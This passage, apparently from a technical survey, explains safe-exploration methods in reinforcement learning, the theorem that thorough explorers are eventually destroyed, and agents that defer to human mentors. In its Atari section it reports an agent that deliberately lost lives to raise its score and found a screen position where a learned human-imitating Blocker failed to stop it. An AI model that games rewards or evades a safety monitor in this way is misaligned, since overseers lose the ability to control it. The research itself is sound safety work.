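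Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, and there is no discounting. For a shortcut between two obstacles, the model predicts a further cost of 9, and the uncertainty penalty is 6. The total is 27, so the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the penalty to 2, the total is 23 and the robot may take the shortcut. More data can therefore expand the set of permitted behaviour without anybody listing it.

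The agent trains its learning policy in a learned model, where breaking the limit harms nobody. Each simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there. If a route earns 4 before that point and the prior policy is estimated to add 6, the route is worth 10, so the agent learns to prefer a route that earns 15 without triggering the prior policy. The agent can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, with no separate constraint to satisfy in simulation. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high in two tasks, because nothing in the simulated episodes showed the agent that it was triggering the prior policy.

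In practice, the agent also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, even though uncertainty counts against an action under the safety rule. The bonus applies even where the agent expects little reward, because data from there may make a better route permissible.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, although the actual cost of an unlucky episode can exceed it. They also proved that total regret over N episodes grows no faster than

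Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, running four times as many episodes would at most double this bound on the total, which halves the average regret per episode. In practice Γ grows as well, so the improvement is slower.

In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from a prior policy that was trained under altered physics, for example with a pole of the wrong length, and then continued training under the correct physics. In all five, it kept the average cost within the limit throughout training and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that kept to the limit. It also succeeded in a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images, and in one where the prior policy came from 2 million stored steps of Safety Gym's Point robot.

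The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to steer round three tyres to reach a goal while choosing an action 60 times a second. The prior policy came from a simulator. The cost of a collision rose with the car's energy. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout.

Other experiments varied parts of the method. With more pessimism, SOOPER kept to the limit more reliably but earned lower rewards. It ended up with a poor policy when the exploration bonus was too small, and wasted time when the bonus was too large. Using a simple brake as the fallback instead of the prior policy still kept the robot within the limit, but it slowed learning because braking provides no information about how to reach the goal.

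### ActSafe and sampled models

SOOPER improves on ActSafe, a 2025 method from some of the same researchers. An ActSafe agent first gathers information without regard to reward, then switches to earning reward. ActSafe guarantees safety throughout and a good policy at the end, but the agent may perform badly until then.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of sampled models. Each model is a complete guess at how the world works, consistent with the data so far. The agent may use a policy only if its predicted cost in every model is below the limit minus a small margin. If the limit is 25, the margin is 1, and four models give predicted costs of 18, 20, 21 and 26, the agent must reject the policy because 26 is above 24, although the average is only about 21. It may use the policy later if new data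 correct the fourth model.

They also turn exploration into a constraint. The agent takes the policy with the highest predicted reward if it expects to learn enough from it, and otherwise looks for a more informative one.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | Sampled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Approximate worst case over plausible models | Cost so far plus a high estimate for the prior policy | Cost limit in every sampled model |
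| Exploration | In a first phase that ignores reward | Throughout, through a bonus | Only when the best-looking policy would teach too little |
| Guarantee about reward | For the final policy | For the whole of training | For the final policy |

On a pendulum swing-up task, the sampling method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with an exploration phase of three or five episodes. In five larger simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, it kept to the limit and earned more reward than SOOPER. Four people worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the older method is unlikely to have skewed the comparison. On the race car, the sampling method again improved on its starting policy within a limit that allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that checked only the average prediction incurred higher costs.

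The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. With a failure probability of δ, the number needed is

log δ / log(1 − e^(−km))

where m is the number of state variables and k grows with the possible error in the initial model and the accuracy required. With k = 3 and δ = 5%, two variables need about 1,200 samples and four need about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their tests with Gaussian processes and five neural networks in the larger tasks. They say plainly that the neural-network version does not inherit the guarantee.

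### When the certificate is wrong

All these methods use a model to judge what is safe, and that model can be wrong. Suppose SafeOpt assumes a smoothness constant of 1 when the true constant is 2, and the setting that looks best is at a distance of 2 from a known safe setting. The agent would choose it even on its last trial, so if it is unsafe, the harm is misdirected exploitation, caused by the model meant to make exploration safe. If the agent instead tries a setting only to enlarge the safe set, the harm comes from exploration, but the error in the model has removed the protection. In both cases, the agent gets the measurement that would correct the model only after trying the unsafe setting.

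SafeOpt's safety proof requires wide margins around each estimate, but every implementation known to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) had used narrower ones chosen by rule of thumb. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, they tested a common choice, two standard deviations, by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. They had given SafeOpt a smoothness constant slightly above the true one, so the narrow margins caused these failures.

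It is easy to see why researchers avoid the margins in the original proof. The width depends on the square root of a factor β, which in both SafeOpt and SafeMDP is

β = 2B + 300 γₜ · log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how complicated the unknown function can be, t is the number of trials, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γₜ (unrelated to the discount factor) measures how much t trials can reveal. With t = 10, δ = 5% and γₜ = 1, β is above 44,000 even if we ignore B. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in their Mars test, which makes the margins about 150 times narrower. They said they wanted to show that less cautious settings could work, and the rover did stay safe, but the theorem doesn't cover that test.

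Newer formulas give much narrower but still valid margins, and Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt around one of them. This version still needs B, a bound on the function's norm, which measures how strongly the function varies compared with the variation assumed in the Gaussian process. Engineers can rarely work out B from what they know about a machine. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody can currently ensure that methods whose safety depends on B are safe in practice.

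Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a second method that needs only the smoothness constant and a limit on measurement noise. An engineer may well know the smoothness constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change. If not, estimating it from data requires trials that must themselves be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves that the resulting method is safe. It describes the smoothness constant as about as hard to estimate as the norm.

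The newer methods for robots make similar assumptions. Wendl and colleagues assume normally distributed random disturbances, known limits on how fast the robot's movements, rewards and costs can change, and a known bound on the norm. They also assume that the true world always lies within the model's range of uncertainty, and that the prior policy is safe in every world that seemed possible at the start. Vignola and colleagues need a known bound on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe for any error within that bound. They argue that some such assumption is unavoidable because nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge.

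When these assumptions hold, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most the chosen failure probability, but they can fail together. If a simulator leaves out wet floors, a prior policy trained in it may be unsafe on them, and a safety check that relies on the same simulator may not detect the problem. SOOPER showed some tolerance for broken assumptions, staying within its limits when Wendl and colleagues added a kind of disturbance that the proof excludes, at up to a quarter of the largest control signal.

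Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. SOOPER's practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several networks, which Wendl and colleagues found reliable in their tests. But SOOPER's image-based task used compressed camera images, and Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can stay low while errors grow in models that work from such images. SOOPER's success on that task is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that disagreement reliably measures uncertainty in these models.

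A learned safety check can also fail because a network's output tends to change gradually, even where the true value jumps. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a safety policy in simulation, along with a network that estimates how many steps the policy needs to return a robot to a safe area. Once a fall is inevitable, the true number is infinite, but the network may give that state nearly the same number as a neighboring state from which the robot can still recover. The robot then keeps exploring when it should have switched to the safety policy. They therefore added a second signal that estimates how close the robot will come to failure, and the safety policy takes over if either signal indicates danger.

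## The theorem that a thorough explorer is destroyed or incapacitated

The methods in the previous section all start from something already known to be safe, and a small example shows why they need to.

### Two mirrored worlds

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b even once moves the agent to a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does. The second world is the same with the actions swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first action.

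Suppose the agent acts for T steps and takes action a first with probability p. Its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one world its expected loss is at least half of what it could have earned. Researchers usually say that an agent has learned its environment if its regret is "sublinear", meaning that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can achieve this in both worlds. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time once the agent enters it.

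Prior knowledge helps only to the extent that it is correct. If the designer is 99% sure that the agent is in the first world, the agent takes action a and its expected loss is 1% of the possible reward. The expected loss stays at 1% because no safe experiment could make the designer more certain.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a similar pair of worlds to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

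### Assumptions that remove the traps

Many reinforcement learning algorithms nevertheless come with proofs of sublinear regret. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most of these proofs assume the agent can recover from every mistake. Most of the algorithms essentially try every possible behaviour.

One way to make mistakes recoverable is to reset the environment after each episode, as in the island gridworld. If the agent enters the bad state once in 1,000 episodes, it loses at most a thousandth of its reward. Another way is to redefine regret so that it compares the agent, in each episode, only with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent stuck in the state that gives 0 reward forever then has no further regret, since no policy could do better there. Plaut and colleagues note that such an agent even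 counts as successful. According to Kosoy, algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A third way is to assume that the environment is ergodic, as most theories of exploration do. In a second sense of the word, which *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) relates to the first, a reward process is ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average over one very long run. An agent that chooses by coin toss in the mirrored worlds earns 0.5 per step on average over many runs, but any single run earns either 1 per step or almost nothing. The expected return is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to one robot.

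*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) relies on an assumption called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best, while another follows the best policy throughout. Recoverability requires the difference between their expected discounted rewards from step t onward to shrink to zero as t grows. This assumption can exclude environments without traps as well as those with them. For example, if climbing out of a pit takes 10 steps without reward, and every step outside gives a reward of 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 65% of its expected discounted reward when it falls in, however late that happens. The loss shrinks to zero only if the agent looks further ahead as time goes on.

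Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that ergodicity, the assumption that the world has no traps, is a worse simplification than most. Theoretical results from a simplified world often roughly hold in the real one; for example, an algorithm built for one kind of random noise usually does only slightly worse with another. But an algorithm that assumes there are no traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it ignores the possibility of such failure.

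### Becoming optimal eventually

The theorem in that paper concerns a goal easier to reach than sublinear regret. Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined this goal in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a constant discount factor γ, a policy's value is its expected return multiplied by 1 − γ, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

Let V*(h) be the best value that any policy could achieve after the history h, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and let V^π(h) be the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

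V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. These include worlds that never return to the same state and worlds whose rules change without warning.

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent takes the worse action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It does so only 20 times in the first million steps, so the average gap between its value and the best possible value tends to zero. The gap at individual steps does not tend to zero, because it is at least 1 − γ whenever the agent takes the worse action. The agent therefore meets the weak standard in this environment but not the strong one. A strongly optimal agent can still explore forever if it does so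 at random and ever more rarely. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore on average about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million, and the expected total grows without limit.

Neither standard counts past mistakes against the agent, because both compare it only with the best performance still possible. In the mirrored worlds, an agent that has taken the wrong action is asymptotically optimal from then on. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, therefore recommends taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps in worlds that contain them. The new theorem shows that even a standard as lenient as asymptotic optimality has much the same effect.

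### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action makes the agent's value approach 1. This still allows occasional rewards of 1. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value never rises above about 0.53. Kosoy's worlds violate the assumption because the right action gives a reward of 1 forever, but they would satisfy it if that reward were 0.9.

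Under this assumption, the three researchers prove a "try everything" lemma. For any plan a computer could follow, any number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often carry out the plan for that many steps from that situation.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a cliff every day and never jumps off. A second world is identical to the real one until the robot's first jump, after which every reward is 1. Since the robot never jumps, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, the best policy jumps when it is at the edge, so its value there is 1. The robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because it receives only the rewards of the real world, which contains no heaven. This gap recurs every day forever, so the robot is not asymptotically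 optimal in the second world. That world is computable, so a robot that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must jump at some point.

If the robot survives, the argument repeats with a world where the reward comes after the second jump, and then one where it comes after the third. No number of unrewarded jumps can rule out a reward on the next one. For a plan with several steps, the proof adds one step at a time, because a robot that keeps completing all but the last step keeps facing the choice of whether to take it.

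The theorem follows quickly. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if there is a plan, a recurring situation, a number of steps and a fixed probability ε above zero, such that following the plan from that situation for that many steps causes the event with a probability of at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows the plan infinitely often. After n separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most

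(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500, and its chance of survival tends to zero as the jumps continue. So any event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent that can no longer bring it about "incapacitated". For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, which requires the dangerous situation to recur in a fixed share of all steps.

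The proof works for any event, including the robot setting fire to a warehouse or injuring a passer-by. The harm counts as harm from exploration under the earlier test, since a robot with nothing to learn would stay away from the edge. Leike and Hutter had already made this criticism of BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

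Such agents exist in theory. The same three researchers had designed a strongly optimal one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019).

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets no date. An agent could work safely for a century before its first jump and still satisfy every condition.

"Incapacitated" is also a technical term, and it covers some agents that work perfectly well. A chess program that can't destroy itself meets the definition from its first move. Cohen, Catt and Hutter chose the word with more capable agents in mind, such as a person or an autopilot, which could lose the ability to destroy themselves only by losing many other abilities. They mention that mental hospitals restrict even pens to prevent self-harm. But a robot behind a shield that blocks every fatal action would also count as incapacitated, although it might do its job well.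 The theorem allows for such a shield but implies that the agent's own learning can't replace it.

An inaccessible event can still happen. Suppose somebody improves the safety net below the cliff after every jump, so that the nth jump is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)². The risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, so destruction is inaccessible if nothing else can cause it. Yet the robot still has a 50% chance of dying eventually if it keeps jumping forever.

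A more basic limit is that the theorem covers only agents that would become optimal in every computable world. A reader of the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so an agent that knows this can find the best policy without exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of that, and that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

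The reader has a good point about the theorem. SafeOpt's smoothness assumption, for example, rules out a heaven one step beyond a disaster. SafeOpt isn't meant to succeed in worlds where that assumption fails, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But the example of the mirrored worlds supports Cohen's reply, because it involves only two hypotheses and no strange physics. Narrowing the range of possible worlds helps only if it removes the uncertainty that the agent cannot safely resolve.

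### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable world, weights each by its plausibility, and takes the action with the highest average value. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because in some worlds it eventually stops exploring. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

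Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate it with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the risky action will always give 0. It divides the other 50% among the possible values of i, giving each a probability of 1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2)), which is 25% for step 0, 8.3% for step 1 and 4.2% for step 2.

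If the agent never tries the risky action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries once at step 0. With a probability of 25% it receives 1 and can go on receiving it, for a value of 1. Otherwise it earns nothing for one step and 0.5 afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45:

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on. Now suppose that it tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will ever pay drops to 1/103. Even if the agent could be sure of catching the change on its next try, that try would be worth at most

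(1/103) × 1 + (102/103) × 0.45 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, and waiting longer before the next try doesn't help, so the agent never explores again. The same calculation rules out further trials after a failure as early as step 9. If the risky action starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will never discover this and will get half the reward it could have had from then on.

### Is it reasonable to stop?

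The three researchers think that giving up can be reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't. As a child, one of them wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be constantly missing out on something wonderful. If ordinary life has a value of 0.5, flying 1 and death 0, the jump is worth taking only if the chance of flying is above 50%. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps having the opportunity must eventually jump, however small that chance is.

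Stopping exploration can also be harmful, because the agent then depends on the beliefs it started with. Leike and Hutter show how bad this can be with a "dogmatic prior", which gives the agent a strong belief that departing even once from some chosen computable policy leads to rewards of 0 forever. In one version the agent is about 91% sure of this, so it expects at most 0.09 from departing. It will stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.1. Since it never departs, it never sees any evidence against its belief. An agent that has to predict a sequence of random-looking bits could keep getting only a third of them right, when guessing would get half.

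That agent is exploiting a wrong model that it will never correct. If its policy does damage, the harm comes from misdirected exploitation, and the agent keeps following the policy to avoid a possible trap. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural but know of no satisfactory rule for recognising a natural one. The problem largely disappears in an ergodic world. An agent that knows its world is ergodic and looks further and further ahead becomes strongly optimal by Bayesian reasoning alone.

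*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends additional exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a possible world at random, weighted by plausibility, and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. Such an agent does explore more, but according to Cohen, Catt and Hutter it also satisfies the try-everything lemma, so it is eventually destroyed if destruction remains accessible.

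Accepting less than asymptotic optimality therefore seems right wherever traps are possible, but Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't determine how much less. In the forum discussion, Cohen said that a Bayesian agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance. When another reader asked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful, Cohen's only suggestion was to match a mentor's performance.

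### When an agent can learn about traps safely

An agent may still do well in a world with traps if it can find out where they are without entering them. Suppose each of Kosoy's worlds also contains a sign that names the dangerous action, and reading it takes one step. An agent that reads the sign and then takes the other action loses at most 1 in either world, however long it continues.

A designer can build on this by listing, for each hypothesis about the world, some actions that would be safe if it were true. The agent explores only with actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, which can make more actions available. Like the expanding safe sets of the previous section, the set of available actions can stop growing before the agent reaches a good policy.

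Even checking whether an agent with given starting beliefs can learn in this way, meaning bring its average regret to zero, is NP-hard. If it can't, the obvious fallback is the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best trade-off given those beliefs. Computing that policy is also NP-hard, even if the computing time is allowed to grow polynomially with the number of states and hypotheses, so in general a practical agent can only approximate it.

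Kosoy concludes that an agent needs prior knowledge to avoid traps, but doesn't consider this a very strong requirement, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do themselves. The difficulty is giving the agent this knowledge. People can write it as a formal specification, but much of it is complex and partly intuitive, so Kosoy prefers to have a person take part while the agent learns.

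## Agents that hand decisions to a person

When a person takes part in an agent's learning, either of them can decide when the person steps in. The person can watch every action and block the dangerous ones, which requires little theory but a lot of labour, or the agent can ask for help when it needs it.

### Blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person review a learning agent's moves in three Atari games before they took effect. The person blocked any move they judged catastrophic, a safe move replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions. This "Blocker" then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

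Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose some outcomes and treated them as if they were:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

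Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing the catastrophe.

Blocking can prevent both kinds of harm because the person judges the move, whatever the agent's reason for it. A new agent moves almost at random, so many of its early mistakes come from exploration. In Road Runner, an agent earns points more easily on Level 1 than on Level 2, so it can raise its score by deliberately dying at the right moment to repeat part of Level 1. This is clearly misdirected exploitation, because the agent would do it even if it had nothing left to learn.

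An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the enemy that chases it. The Blocker presumably failed there because that position looks unlike the rest of the game. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. As with a learned reward, optimisation had led the agent to exploit an error in a network trained on human judgements.

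A comparison agent that received the penalties but was not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. An agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes while its network kept learning. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 3 in 1,000, and to zero if the agent also always chose its most likely move. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

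### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour needed to train a Blocker as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once every 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

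The estimated labour is greater for games where the danger is harder to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that this would require a year or more of labour. At 0.8 seconds per frame, that many frames would take about two and a half years without a break.

The method also assumes that the person recognises danger in time. Saunders and colleagues used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a player can prevent just before they happen, and slowed the games down while the person was watching. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. A car crash would not qualify either if the car is already going too fast to stop when the supervisor sees the pedestrian.

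One suggestion was to let the person rest while the agent is in familiar situations and call them back when it approaches something new. Whatever decides when to call them back must never miss a new kind of danger. The agents in the rest of this section try to make that decision themselves.

### Asking when there is something to learn

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves the theorem that thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated, and also presents Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. It measures learning by the expected KL divergence between its beliefs after the mentor has acted and its current beliefs.

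Suppose Mentee has two hypotheses, and watching the mentor would settle which is true. If they are equally likely, the expected gain is 0.69 nats of information. If one already has a probability of 99%, the expected gain is only 0.056 nats, so Mentee is less likely to ask. The probability of asking tends to zero as there is less left to learn. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test where some mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak, Mentee did better than both the mentor and agents designed for asymptotic optimality.

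The guarantee doesn't require Mentee to find the best possible policy in every computable world, the requirement that made the thorough explorers dangerous. But, like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't count past mistakes, because it compares Mentee's long-run performance with that of a mentor starting from Mentee's current situation.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy proves a bound that counts such mistakes in full. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can take an action itself or delegate the choice to an advisor and see what the advisor does. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

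The agent divides time into short intervals and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, it acts; otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

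If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the next interval, and delegates when no action passes.

The check works because the advisor must meet two conditions in every state. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor must also take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some fixed ε. If ε = 0.1, an advisor who takes the best action slightly more than one time in ten is good enough, as long as the other actions don't lead into traps.

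In the mirrored worlds of the previous section, the agent needs to delegate only once. Neither action passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes a in the world where a is safe and b in the other world, so the agent learns from the advisor's choice which world it is in and can continue alone.

In general, each delegation provides at least a minimum amount of information about which hypothesis is true. Since the agent starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, the expected number of delegations is limited too. Ignoring constants, the bounds are:

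| Discount factor γ | Approximate horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Regret, (1 − γ)^(−3/4) | Delegations, (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 steps | 32,000 | 32 |

With a horizon 100 times as long, regret falls from 10% to about 3% of the reward at stake, while the number of delegations only roughly triples.

The regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a tenfold increase in N multiplies the bound by more than 30. Keeping the same relative regret after that increase would require a horizon more than a million times as long. The designer must also choose the interval length and the threshold to suit the discount factor.

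An agent that discards unlikely hypotheses can take small risks instead of delegating forever. But it may discard the true hypothesis, and then its safety check no longer protects it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter combine a mentor with pessimism. Their agent considers a finite or countably infinite set of world-models, some of which may describe worlds that never return to the same state. It assigns each model a probability, or weight, and updates the weights as it observes what happens.

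The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It values a policy π by the lowest expected return that any of these top models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest such value:

maximise over π the minimum of V(π, ν) over the top models ν

Here V(π, ν) is the expected return of π in model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Robust Markov decision processes use the same max-min idea.

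The agent also has beliefs about the mentor's policy. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if

mentor's value > pessimistic value + random noise

The noise is always positive and can be arbitrarily small. The agent also defers if its pessimistic value is zero, which means every policy leads to total loss in at least one top model.

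### One setting for both harms

Suppose the agent has four models and must choose between a novel act and a familiar one:

| Model | Weight | Value of the novel act | Value of the familiar act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

On average, the novel act is worth about 0.79, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include the first three models, because the first two have a combined weight of only 0.90. The novel act is then worth 0.1 in the worst case, and the agent takes the familiar one. With β = 0.85, the first two models are enough. The novel act is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it.

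If model 3 is true, an agent that takes the novel act because it is the best choice under models 1 and 2 causes harm through misdirected exploitation. With β = 0.95, the agent avoids this harm by rejecting the act if it is unacceptable under model 3, even if it is the best choice under the other two.

The same veto limits exploration. A merely curious agent might try the novel act to find out which model is right, but the pessimistic agent takes into account the loss the act would cause in model 3. It can still gather information when doing so is safe in every top model. In the mirrored worlds with a sign, for example, it would read the sign first because that plan does well in both worlds.

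The agent leaves riskier exploration to the mentor. Suppose the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the mentor's value under the randomly drawn models is 0.8. With β = 0.95, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.5, so it defers with 15% probability. With β = 0.85, its pessimistic value is 0.8, so it doesn't defer.

Suppose the mentor takes the novel act and gets a result that had a 90% chance under models 1 and 2 but only a 10% chance under models 3 and 4. The weights become about 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 and 0.002. The weights of the first two models now sum to more than 0.95, so if the values in the table are unchanged, even the more pessimistic agent will take the novel act next time. If the mentor never takes it, the agent may never learn that it was safe, and forgoes the extra reward.

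### What Cohen and Hutter proved

If the agent's models include the true world and its mentor-models include the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor tends to zero.

The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads always earns a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0.5. Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

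The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. With a sufficiently high β, the agent probably never causes such an event for the first time; if either the agent or the mentor does, it is the mentor. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it, but a computer must be able to recognise it within time and memory limits that the designer sets.

The proof uses a modified copy of the model of the true world, in which every reward is 0 once the event happens. Until then, the copy and the original predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the copy's weight relative to the original's. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the top models, and under it every policy that would immediately cause the event has a value of 0. The agent then chooses another policy, or defers if no other policy has a positive value.

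The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the true world's starting weight and c is the copy's starting weight as a fraction of w. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.001, the designer needs β = 0.999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can bring w close to 1, but β would still have to be about 0.99999. Events that take more code to describe have a smaller c and need an even higher β.

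The theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately. An action that will probably cause a disaster later can itself count as an event, but recognising such an action may take more computation than the designer has allowed for.

### The price of that much pessimism

In a forum post about the design, Cohen wrote that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made us confident it was safe. The agent might need many more observations before it began to act, and might never do much better than a person. Rohin Shah commented that it might end up always deferring. The second performance result rules out permanent deferral for any fixed β, but does not limit how long the agent can take to become independent.

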